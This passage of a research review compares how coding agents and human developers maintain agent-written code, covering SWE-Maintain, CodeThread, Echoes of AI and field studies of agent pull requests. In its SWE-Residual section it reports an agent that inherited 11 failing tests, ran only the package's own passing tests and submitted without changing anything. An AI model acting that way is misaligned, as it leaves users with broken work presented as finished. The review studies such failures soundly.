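An agent restoring a function in CodeThread has little room to design anything. It receives a list of the functions to write, with their arguments fixed, inside a structure that human developers chose. It would have no opportunity to spread an invoice format over five parts of a program, or to replace a standard library with a hand-written loop as Opus 4.7 did in SlopCodeBench. The experiment may therefore understate the maintenance problems caused by code that an agent designs freely.

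On the other hand, the benchmarks may have exaggerated the drop in success on agent-written code. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 70 of the 89 successes lost on the shared tasks, and OpenAI's audit found that many of the benchmark's broken tasks have tests that enforce details the prompt never mentions. Such tests may favour the developers' own version of the code, as clean starts may in task chains.

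Memorised solutions could also favour the human version, because a patch that a model remembers from training was written for that code. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve Verified tasks they had seen in training, but it found much less memorisation on Pro. Agent code lowered scores more on Pro, by about 6.8 points on average, than on Verified, where it lowered them by 3.8. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

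The same model wrote and maintained the code in every agent-on-agent run, so the results don't show how well a different model, or a human developer, would maintain it. Newer models have also superseded all four. The four solved 39% to 46% of the shared Pro tasks on human code, while the best pass rate on the benchmark's full public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before OpenAI's audit in July 2026. A stronger agent might notice a disabled option before building on it, or might not disable it at all.

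## SWE-Maintain: separating broken behaviour from code that is hard to change

CodeThread discards agent-written code that fails an existing test, so it cannot show how much trouble such code causes later. In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues kept the failing code and compared it with agent-written code that passes its earlier tests. From this comparison, they concluded that the debt lies mainly in inherited test failures.

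### Three tasks and two histories

SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three maintenance tasks, called events, from the history of one project. Most events are bug fixes, new features or changes in behaviour. The researchers based the instructions on the original commit messages and any linked issues. For 192 of the 300 events they used the developers' tests, and for the other 108 they wrote tests from the instructions without consulting the developers' patches.

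They certified each episode by applying the developers' three patches in order and running the tests after each one. With S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the code after each patch, and T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the tests of each event, they required that

S₁ passes T₁

S₂ passes T₁ and T₂

S₃ passes T₁, T₂ and T₃

In six episodes, the third patch deliberately changed behaviour covered by an earlier event's tests, so the researchers retired the outdated tests. The replay shows that one codebase can pass all the remaining tests together, so conflicting requirements can't be the reason an agent's code fails an earlier test.

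Each agent then attempts the second and third events twice, once from the developers' history and once from its own. Suppose the three events in the billing program are adding credit notes, exporting them to a file and changing the date format. The agent would attempt the date change on the developers' version of the first two features and again on the version it wrote itself. The instruction, model, limits and hidden tests are the same for both attempts, and every event begins with a new conversation. If the agent produced no valid change for an event, the next event starts from the code as it was before the failed attempt.

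Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four of the systems are agents, and the fifth, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a patch and checking it. Two episodes are missing for one combination of system and model, which leaves 1,996 pairs of attempts at later events.

Pan and colleagues' criticism of sequential benchmarks is unfair to ChainSWE, because Jin and colleagues also ran every bug from the developers' code. SWE-Maintain adds a way to sort the agent-made starting points by whether they pass earlier tests.

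### What the first event shows about chance

The first event starts from identical code in both histories, so any difference there comes from chance. On average, the runs that became the agents' own histories solved 1.8 percentage points more of the first events (95% interval 0.0 to +3.7). Each cell in the table gives the difference for Luna, then for DeepSeek, and a negative number means agents did worse on their own history.

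| System | First event | Later tasks | Later tasks, with earlier tests also passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | +1.0 / +7.0 | −6.5 / −6.0 | −20.5 / −13.5 |
| Agentless | +4.0 / +3.0 | −5.0 / −3.5 | −11.0 / −3.1 |
| SE-Agent | 0.0 / 0.0 | −8.5 / −0.5 | −21.0 / −11.5 |
| OpenHands | +2.0 / +3.0 | −5.0 / −6.0 | −15.5 / −12.5 |
| Claude Code | +1.0 / −4.0 | −5.5 / −9.5 | −17.0 / −14.5 |

The result for a single combination can differ by as much as 7 points when the code is unchanged, so individual rows are weak evidence of which system copes best with its own history. The average over all the pairs is more reliable. The share of later tasks that agents solved was 5.6 points lower on their own history (interval −7.2 to −4.1), and it was lower in all ten combinations. Luck at the first event can't explain this, because it slightly favoured the agents' own histories.

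The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second event to 7.2 at the third. When success also required all tests from earlier events to pass, agents resolved 33.6% of later events starting from the developers' code and 19.6% starting from their own, a much larger loss of 14.0 points.

Agents also broke earlier behaviour when they started from the developers' code, which had passed every earlier test. Starting from that history, they solved an average of about 46% of the later tasks, so roughly a quarter of their otherwise successful changes must have broken an earlier test.

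### Starting from code that already fails

Of the 1,996 agent-made starting points, 1,349 (68%) already failed a test from an earlier event. The table separates these from the rest. "Resolved" means the new task works and all earlier tests pass.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Resolved from developers' code | Resolved from own code | Difference | Difference for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
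| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes earlier tests, next task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The 1.9% is so low largely because of how resolving an event is defined. To resolve an event from failing code, an agent has to repair an old fault that the instruction doesn't mention, without seeing the tests that reveal it. The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is better evidence that inherited failures make further work harder.

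Many of these failures are unfinished work rather than damage to something that used to work. Agents failed about 57% of the first events in their own histories, and after each of those failures they began the second event with code that was already failing. Pan and colleagues classified the failing tests from the preceding event. In 28% of cases the agent had produced no valid change, in 38% the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26% there were missing names, missing attributes or mismatched function signatures. They could not classify the rest.

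Some of the missing names may be ones that only the developers would have chosen, as in the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. This does not account for the whole effect, because where the inherited code only gave wrong results, the agents' solve rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower when they started from their own code (interval −7.7 to −1.0).

In the library python_unidiff, which reads files describing changes to code, Claude Code with DeepSeek had to add a function that accepts the description as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the newline characters, and the hidden tests failed. In the next event, the agent had to make the main constructor accept strings too. It wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its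 own, it read its earlier function, copied the line-splitting into the constructor and failed again.

Other experiments also find that agents rarely repair faults they inherit. *SWE-Residual* (2026) examines agents that take over a task after another agent's incomplete attempt. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the continuations that failed, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start. The same agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of those tests when they began the task from scratch, so the tests were not too hard. In one case, 11 tests were failing when the agent took over. The agent inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing a file.

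Agents in SWE-Residual were asked to finish the job, whereas agents in FeatureArc extend one feature over several stages and nobody reports a failure to them. Wang and colleagues found that FeatureArc agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. Agents noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. They therefore seem to have more trouble noticing errors than repairing them.

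### Starting from code that passes

In the 647 pairs where the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, possibly because agents had sometimes done part of the next task in advance. To check, Pan and colleagues ran the next event's fail-to-pass tests before the agent began. Ten starting points already passed, and environment errors prevented the check in 18 others. Without these 28 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

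This is not evidence that agents' code is the better foundation, because the two histories differed by 1.8 points at the first event, when the code was identical. The claim that any disadvantage is at most half a point holds only when success includes passing the earlier tests. For the new task alone, the estimate is a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. The two measures differ because agents broke earlier tests somewhat more often when they started from the developers' code. It is unclear why they did so.

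Even with no average loss, inherited code could still hinder some tasks and help others. Among the 619 pairs, the agent succeeded only when it started from its own code in 53, which Pan and colleagues call facilitation, and only when it started from the developers' code in 36, which they call hindrance. They tested whether six properties of the agent's earlier change were associated with these outcomes. The table gives the factor by which the odds of hindrance change when a property rises by one standard deviation, calculated from their coefficients.

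| Property of the earlier change | What it measures | Odds of hindrance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess changed lines | How many more lines the agent changed than the developers | 1.20 (0.52–2.69) |
| File divergence | How far its choice of files differed from the developers' | 0.45 (0.18–1.07) |
| Future-function alignment | How far it touched functions that the next developer patch modifies | 1.39 (0.77–2.83) |
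| Cognitive complexity | How complex the changed code is compared with the developers' | 0.70 (0.11–5.21) |
| Affected dependents | How much other code depends on what it changed | 1.48 (0.66–5.58) |
| Co-change alignment | How far it changed code that the project usually changes together | 1.82 (0.62–5.81) |

None of the six predicted hindrance, since every interval includes 1. But with only 36 cases, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The interval for cognitive complexity runs from a ninefold reduction in the odds of hindrance to a fivefold increase.

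There may also have been little hindrance to predict. In Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs, one agent would solve 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% every time, so more than a quarter of the tasks gave mixed results when attempted from the same starting code. In SWE-Maintain, the two attempts disagreed in 89 of the 619 pairs (14%), and chance alone could produce many of those. Counting how often the two attempts at the first event disagreed would give a direct estimate of how much disagreement is due to chance.

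Future-function alignment did predict facilitation. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 2.2 times the odds that the agent succeeded only when it started from its own code, and with 14% fewer tokens when it succeeded from both starting points. This may be because an agent that has already worked on the right functions has less left to do. But the measure uses the developers' next patch, so nobody could calculate it in advance.

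### The missing xrange

One of Pan and colleagues' examples comes close to code that works but resists change. The library parse_crontab reads schedules for recurring jobs, and the first event asked the agent to make it run under Python 3. The old code used `xrange`, a Python 2 function for counting through a loop, which Python 3 replaced with `range`. The developers solved the problem once for the whole module:

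```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

They also defined in one place which types count as numbers. Claude Code with DeepSeek changed only the calls inside `next()`, the function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two events.

By the third event, the project's developers had added code to the module that used `xrange` and the shared list of number types. The agent had to make the module accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because code unrelated to the request used those names, which did not exist there.

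The developers' version resembles the exporter with a single definition, and the agent's resembles the one with scattered definitions. Yet the agent's code failed here because other people had added code that relied on a line missing from the agent's version. A developer working on that version would have seen the error as soon as the new code ran, and would probably have written `range` or added the missing line.

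It is also unclear how the newer code got there. Pan and colleagues say they leave out the commits between selected events, which applies to 139 of the 200 later events. If developers' code did enter other agent-made versions in this way, it would have put the agents' histories at a disadvantage, which would make the absence of a loss where earlier tests pass more convincing.

### How far the conclusion reaches

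The programs in SWE-Maintain are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. A current model can read all of that before it edits anything, so a scattered design does little to hinder it. The developers' median patch changes only one file and 17 lines, excluding tests, which leaves few design decisions to get wrong.

FeatureArc, whose stages have a median of 426 source lines, provides some evidence on larger changes. Agents passed the new tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. When all earlier stages had passed, between 66.6% and 77.7% of the next stages also passed, with no downward trend as features grew. This fits Pan and colleagues' conclusion. But FeatureArc has no runs from the developers' code, and the runs that reach a late stage without a failure tend to involve stronger agents and easier features. That selection could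 hide gradual harm from poor structure.

Selection also affects SWE-Maintain, because agent-written code passes its earlier tests more often when the tasks are easy. When agents started from the developers' code, they resolved 54.3% of later events in the group where agent-written code had passed those tests, compared with 23.7% in the group where it had failed. The comparison within each group is fair because both attempts concern the same event. But it can't show whether agents' code would be hard to change in the more difficult cases, which make up two thirds of the starting points, because broken behaviour there obscures any effect of structure.

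In some later events, inherited code is unlikely to affect the result. Only 122 of the 200 (61%) modify a file that an earlier developer patch also modified. If poor structure could affect only those events, and they make up the same share of the group that passes its earlier tests, a loss of 3.8 points on the new task, the worst the interval allows, would mean a loss of about 6 points on those events.

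Three events are also a short history, and code that is slightly awkward after two changes might be much harder to work with after fifty. The measured effort shows no early sign of this. On 325 events that agents resolved from both histories, they used only about 3% more tokens when they started from their own. Trivedi and Schmitt compared cleaner and messier versions of larger repositories and found the clearest savings on tasks that crossed module boundaries, where agents read 10.7% fewer tokens in the cleaner version. Only about a third of SWE-Maintain's events span several modules or change a public interface.

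The experiment's design also affects the measured size of the inherited-failure problem. Agents never see the hidden tests from earlier events, whereas developers normally add tests to the repository with each change. An agent that could run those tests would probably notice and repair some of its mistakes, so 68% may be too high for a well-run project. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests of earlier tasks after every change. They also advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping those tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for structural drift. The experiment provides no evidence that this second recommendation holds for large systems or human maintainers.

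### Why CodeThread found a loss

In CodeThread the inherited code also had to pass existing tests, yet agents' success rate on follow-on tasks was about 5 points lower than when they built on human-written code. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement between CodeThread and SWE-Maintain. Treating CodeThread's roughly 2,500 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 7 points for the loss. SWE-Maintain's comparable figure, which also requires older behaviour to keep working, is consistent with a loss of at most half a point.

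Still, both experiments ran each attempt only once. SWE-Maintain's first event shows how much two runs from identical code can differ, but CodeThread has no equivalent.

Untested behaviour seems the most likely reason for the gap. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite functions that the rest of the program already relied on, so any unnoticed change in behaviour could break something, as the disabled option did in their TypeScript example. In SWE-Maintain, agents mostly add or correct behaviour, and less existing code depends on the details of what they write. The follow-on task in CodeThread also targets the rewritten functions, so such a fault is hard to avoid in the next change. Overlap alone is probably not harmful, since in SWE-Maintain earlier work on the right functions was associated with success.

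The strength of the tests matters for the same reason. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers' fix modified, and can therefore accept a patch that breaks behaviour elsewhere. CodeThread takes its tests from benchmarks of this type. SWE-Maintain's tests target the behaviour the agent was just asked to write, so passing them is better evidence about the inherited change, although they are not complete specifications either.

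The experiments also used different models, which could account for much of the disagreement, since the loss in CodeThread varied widely between models. SWE-Maintain's two models are newer but not the strongest of their generation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, lowest-cost model in a series led by Sol.

The average follow-on change in CodeThread involves 6.3 functions in 3.3 files, but on SWE-Bench Pro, which accounts for most of the lost successes, it involves 10.7 functions. More code gives an agent more opportunities both to depart from the original behaviour and to organise the program badly, so a larger loss on larger tasks wouldn't show which of the two was responsible.

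### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could prepare three versions of the same inherited code:

- the developers' version;
- an agent's version that passes the available tests;
- the agent's version with its behaviour corrected but its structure left alone.

To make the corrected version, they would run many generated inputs through the agent's code and the developers' code, compare the results, and fix any differences that violate the request or affect other parts of the program. In the TypeScript example, they would remove the stray "disabled" property and change nothing else. Agents would then attempt the same follow-on task on every version. They would attempt it twice on the developers' version, to measure how much results vary by chance.

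| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Untested behaviour | Correcting the behaviour removes most of the loss |
| Hard-to-change structure | The loss remains after the correction |
| Weak tests | The loss shrinks among agent versions that also pass a stronger set of tests |
| Choice of models | The loss depends on which model wrote or maintains the code |
| Task size | The loss appears with changes of several hundred lines but not with 17-line patches |
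| Chance | The two sets of runs on the developers' version differ as much as the agent's version does from it |

The tasks would have to range from small patches to changes across several modules, with each model maintaining code written by the other models as well as its own. Researchers should also record token use and repeated edits, because code structure may affect how much effort a task takes before it affects whether the model succeeds.

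Repeated runs would make the experiment expensive but feasible. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point difference about 36. By the same rule, two runs would be enough to detect a loss as large as CodeThread's. Nine runs of 500 tasks from four starting points, including the control, would come to 18,000 attempts for each pairing of a writer with a maintainer, less than a third of the number Bjarnason and colleagues collected.

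## Human developers changing code written with AI

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain used coding agents as maintainers, and Patel and colleagues did not have people attempt the same follow-on tasks. Yet people still do most of this maintenance. In the repositories that *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) covers, people made 88.6% of the commits that modified code written by agents under human supervision, and 85.7% of those that modified code written by the autonomous agent Devin.

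A resolve rate measures whether changes worked, but not how long the maintainer spent working out what the code does. A developer may need hours to read a small program that an agent can read in full before its first edit, and usually relies on a partial understanding from earlier work. The person who wrote the exporter with five scattered definitions probably remembers the fifth, but a colleague has to find it, and a developer who had an AI assistant write the code may have to as well.

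### One feature, then another developer

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment with human maintainers, reported in *Echoes of AI*. They collected 151 working solutions between October 2024 and January 2025, about 95% of them from professional developers. The volunteers' median age group was 40 to 49, which is unusual in a field where many experiments rely on students.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application. They produced 39 solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without one. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

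The application, RecipeFinder, has about 2,000 lines in 47 files. Consultants who helped design the study deliberately gave it a poor structure and a bug. The first feature filters recipes by total cooking and preparation time, and the second by cost per serving. Both involve the same search function, so the second developer has to work with the first developer's code. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, which excluded obviously broken code.

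In *Echoes of AI*, the second developers did not know who had written the code they received. Some may have suspected AI, because the call for volunteers advertised a study of software development with AI assistants. Such suspicions can change how people work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers searched and checked more when told that a machine had generated the code. They repaired it better but reported a heavier workload. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) isolates the effect of the label by giving reviewers only human-written code and presenting some of it as model-written. In *Echoes of AI*, suspicion was probably about equally common in both groups because the code was assigned at random.

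Borg and colleagues preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They compared four outcomes at the end of the second phase, including test coverage (the share of lines that the program's own tests run) and perceived productivity (measured with ten questionnaire items).

| Outcome | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
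|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Average Code Health (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Average perceived productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences is statistically significant.

### What the result rules out

The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.5). With 75 people, the chance was about 57% for a medium-sized effect and 17% for a small one (d of 0.2). They conclude that the experiment is evidence against large effects but doesn't show that there is no effect.

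For completion time, the interval runs from 52% faster to 22% slower than the control group's median. A 22% slowdown in later changes could quickly cancel the time saved by writing the original code with an assistant. In the first phase, developers with an assistant had a median time 30.7% shorter than the others, although they had chosen to work that way. At that rate, a feature that takes 100 minutes by hand would take about 69 with an assistant. If each later change of the same size took 22 minutes longer, two changes would add 44 minutes, more than the 31 saved. But the data are equally compatible with AI-assisted code being much quicker to extend.

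A second, Bayesian analysis combined the data with prior assumptions about the effect. It estimated that code from a habitual AI user made the next developer 12.6% faster, with an interval from 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability of any speed-up was 76% under neutral assumptions but below 40% under pessimistic ones, so the data were too weak to show whether such code speeds up or slows down the next developer.

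Much of the imprecision comes from how differently developers approached the task. The instructions asked for "a high level of quality" without defining it. One developer recorded 13 hours, not counting at least 12 more spent studying the technology, which the researchers excluded. Another thought the code changes themselves had taken less than five minutes. Many had to learn the framework or struggled to set up their computers. About half of the participants did not finish in one sitting, and for most of them the researchers used the developers' own time estimates. Completion time therefore includes setup and voluntary tidying as well as the work the inherited code required.

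The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because the 75 developers started from 51 different solutions and the analysis does not adjust for several people inheriting the same code.

Two-thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. The researchers invited about three developers for each first-phase solution, so roughly 34% of those invited to extend AI-assisted code finished, compared with 32% of the others. These similar rates give little sign that awkward code made people give up. If it had, the times of those who finished would understate how much such code slows developers down.

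### Habitual AI users and Code Health

Sixteen first-phase developers in the AI group strongly agreed that they habitually used AI assistants. Borg and colleagues estimate that an assistant made such users 55.9% faster at the first feature, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure of about 60%. Their code also had slightly higher Code Health after somebody else extended it, by 0.10 points (interval 0.02 to 0.19).

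This is weak evidence that skilled AI use makes code easier to maintain. The first developer's Java skill made a larger difference, 0.16 points between beginners and advanced programmers. The statistical model also assumes that the effect of using AI has the same direction at every level of experience and only grows with habit, so it could not have shown that assistants improve habitual users' code but harm occasional users' code.

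The researchers averaged Code Health over the whole application, so adding simple code could raise the score, as with the Maintainability Index. One AI-assisted solution with the second-highest score of the first phase added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, test code and a large styling library.

Second-phase developers made an already complex method worse in 22 of the 40 AI-assisted solutions and 11 of the 35 control solutions, usually by adding another branch to the search function for the new cost filter. Developers in the control group more often passed many basic values, such as numbers and text, between functions (9 of 35 solutions, compared with 3 of 40). The first developers in that group had tended to divide the work into smaller functions. The inherited design seems to have influenced what the next person wrote, even though the experiment found no reliable difference in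 time. However, the experiment made about 20 such comparisons, so some of these gaps could be due to chance.

### Assistants of 2024

The developers in the AI group mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, either to complete code as they typed or to answer questions in a chat. The researchers saw nobody give the whole task to an autonomous agent. The results therefore apply to code that people wrote with AI help, and provide little evidence about changes written entirely by a current agent.

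The experiment also compared only a small amount of code. The median first-phase solution added 123 lines with AI and 166 without. The second developers mostly had to read the original application, which was the same in both groups. Even if the AI-assisted lines had been much harder to understand, they would have slowed only part of the work. The experiment ended after one extension, too soon to show any gradual decline in maintainability.

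Borg works for CodeScene, and three other authors work for Equal Experts, a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. Preregistration and public data reduce the risk of bias from these commercial ties, and the completion times do not depend on CodeScene's score. But the paper's advice that developers who like AI assistants should keep using them is stronger than its results support, because the intervals do not rule out a maintenance slowdown large enough to cancel the time saved. Preferring such tools may still be reasonable on other grounds.

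### What the first developer fails to learn

In *Echoes of AI*, the second developers in both groups were new to the code. The experiment therefore could not detect problems that arise when the original developer stays on the project but knows the code less well because an assistant wrote it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this effect with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted faults in both of the participant's methods and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. The estimated times adjust for differences between tasks and participants.

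| Code | Share of faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People who worked with a chatbot therefore understood the code better than a stranger would, but less well than if they had written it themselves. The gap between the first two rows is uncertain, with an interval of about 1% to 38% for the time saving. Part of the gap also comes from memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code. They took the test in the same session, so that advantage would probably shrink over several months.

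On methods this short, the chatbot saved time overall despite the lost understanding, since it cut programming by about ten minutes and lengthened the later search for faults by half a minute. The lost understanding could matter much more in a large system, where a developer has to know how the many parts fit together. The experiment also cannot show whether developers new to the code find model-written code harder than human-written code, because a model had written two of the three unseen methods.

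### Extending a program that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the missing comparison. Fifty-four computer science students built a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 25-square board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the game themselves.

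The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, most of which they could no longer see. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, with only the limited chatbot for help. They had not been told about either test in advance.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
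| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users knew much less about what their code contained and what its parts did. The groups scored almost the same on questions about the effect of a change, which were the closest to maintenance, but Balepur and colleagues suspect that those questions were too easy.

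In the extension task, agent users met 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements, with an interval from 16 points fewer to 24 points more. The researchers think that two effects cancelled out. They estimate that starting with a more complete game raised agent users' results by 17.7 points, while poorer understanding of the code lowered them by 20.4 points. These estimates are less reliable than the overall comparison because the study randomized which tool students used but not how well they understood the code. Students who understood more may also have been better at extending programs for other reasons.

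These students had also prompted the agent themselves and watched the game take shape, so they started with more knowledge than a developer who takes over agent-written code from someone else. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which developers new to the code change code written wholly by agents and human-written code that does the same job.

### What the missing experiment would need

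Researchers would need several agents and several experienced developers to build the same features, large enough that their design affects the next change. As in the three-version experiment for agents, the researchers would first correct any differences in behaviour between the versions. New developers would then extend the programs without knowing who or what wrote them. The researchers would have to hide the names in the project's history but keep the comments, because maintainers inherit those too. At the end, participants would guess who wrote the code, which would show how well the concealment had worked.

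A ready-made programming environment and a clear standard for finished work would remove much of the variation that affected *Echoes of AI*. Each developer could also extend one agent-written program and one human-written program, with different features and in random order. People would then serve as their own comparison, which greatly reduces the number needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, approximately

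separate groups: total participants = 31.4 ÷ d²

both kinds of code per person: participants = 15.7 × (1 − r) ÷ d²

where r is the correlation between a person's two results. For a small effect, with d at 0.2, separate groups would need about 785 people. If r were 0.5, about 196 people doing two tasks each would be enough. At the completion rate in *Echoes of AI*, that would still take nearly 600 volunteers.

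Besides total time, the researchers should record how long people read before their first edit and test whether they can predict the effects of a change. Some participants should be able to question the developer responsible for the original code, since colleagues often do. If that developer had an agent write everything, there may be nobody who can answer. Another group should work with a current agent, because a tool that explains unfamiliar code could remove much of the reading time, or leave the developer responsible for a second change they don't understand.

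## Agent-written code in live repositories

Experiments with human maintainers are small because every change takes someone's time. In public repositories, maintainers have already made thousands of changes to agent-written code as part of their normal work. But developers chose which tasks to give an agent, which results to merge and which files to work on afterwards, so the work was not assigned at random. Researchers also have to work out which code an agent wrote.

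### Identifying an agent's work

Agents leave several kinds of traces. Some open pull requests from a bot account, such as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, or on a branch whose name begins with `codex/` or `copilot/`. Others add a trailer to the commit message, a final line that names the agent as co-author. Many field studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests labelled from such traces. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened up to August 2025, according to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*

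A labelled pull request may still contain human work. Rahman and colleagues inspected the commits in 325 merged agent pull requests. The agent made all the substantive code changes in 67.1%, an agent and a person both contributed in 21.8%, and a person made all the changes in 6.2%. The rest were unclear.

The opposite error, counting agent-written code as human, is harder to measure because a developer who commits an agent's code under their own name may leave no trace of the agent. Codex opened 87% of AIDev's agent pull requests but doesn't sign its commits, so researchers who identify agents by commit have to exclude it. Mislabelling in either direction mixes the two groups, which tends to hide real differences between them.

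### Who edits AI-written files

Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, tracked new files in 100 repositories, each with more than 100 stars. From each repository, they sampled up to ten files created by Copilot, Claude Code, Devin or Cursor, and an equal number created by people in the same period. They collected every later commit to those files through the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history.

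| | AI-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 508 | 508 |
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Commits that add features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Commits that fix bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Commits that refactor | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Commits that only change documentation | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Commits made by people | 83.2% | 93.0% |

In the first month, AI-written files received about half as many commits as human-written ones, and each commit changed a smaller share of the file. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, AI-written files averaged about 3.0 commits and human-written files about 3.3, so the two groups differed mainly in how soon the edits came.

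Sawada and colleagues' estimate that people made 83.2% of the edits to AI-written files is probably too high. They identified agents by the names of their bot accounts, so they counted a commit as human if a developer wrote it with an agent's help but made it under their own name. The estimate is also a share of commits, not hours of work.

### Three reasons for few edits

Suppose an agent wrote three files for the billing program, and nobody has edited any of them for six months. The first calculates tax correctly, and the tax rules have not changed. The second produces a report that no customer opens. The third is the exporter that defines its format in five places. When a customer asked for a new format, the developer could not tell what changing the exporter would break, so they wrote a second one.

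All three files have the same edit count, but only the first file's count is evidence of good code. The third file may take the most work to maintain, and that work appears as a new file elsewhere in the repository.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid AI-written code because it is hard to understand, or that some of it may not be in active use, but they accept that they cannot separate these explanations. Developers may also keep agents away from critical files, which tend to need the most attention. Comparing AI-written and human-written files from the same repositories doesn't solve this problem, because developers had already decided which files an agent would write. A better comparison would record how often each file's code runs and how often developers work around it instead of changing it.

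### Churn and the survival of lines

Some industry figures suggest that AI-assisted code needs more edits soon after it is written. GitClear examined about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023. According to Rahman and colleagues, its report found that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, was rising as AI assistants spread. GitClear sells code-analytics tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that code quality is slipping.

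Even if the figures are accurate, a trend across all code does not show what caused it. Suppose churn rises from 3% to 4% while AI comes to write a fifth of new lines. If churn in human code stayed at 3%, churn in AI code must be 8%. But total churn would also be 4% if it had risen to 4% in both kinds of code, perhaps because companies were releasing more often or the sample had gained younger projects. Trends in duplication and refactoring across all code have the same problem. GitClear's data also begin before AI assistants were in wide use and end before most coding agents existed.

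Rahman and colleagues compared labelled code directly. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until someone changed or deleted the line, or until the end of 2025. Within two weeks, developers had modified 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of Devin's lines and 8.3% of lines from the other four agents, which work under closer supervision. These percentages weight every pull request equally.

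By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. Within the same repository, they modified agent lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.93).

Whether agent code lasts longer is less certain. When every line counts equally, a few huge pull requests dominate, and the ratio of 0.91 is no longer statistically significant. Most code from the supervised agents was also merged later in the year than the human code. Comparing it only with human code merged in the same repository and month gives a ratio of 0.96, with a wide interval of 0.74 to 1.24. But no version of the line-level analysis shows that developers modify agent code significantly sooner, so the analysis gives little support to the idea that agent code is disposable.

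Part of the difference comes from which files agents work in. Adjusting for each file's age, its recent changes, and whether it is a test file moves the ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. This is some evidence for the second explanation for the low number of edits, because agents' lines seem to end up more often in files that developers seldom change anyway.

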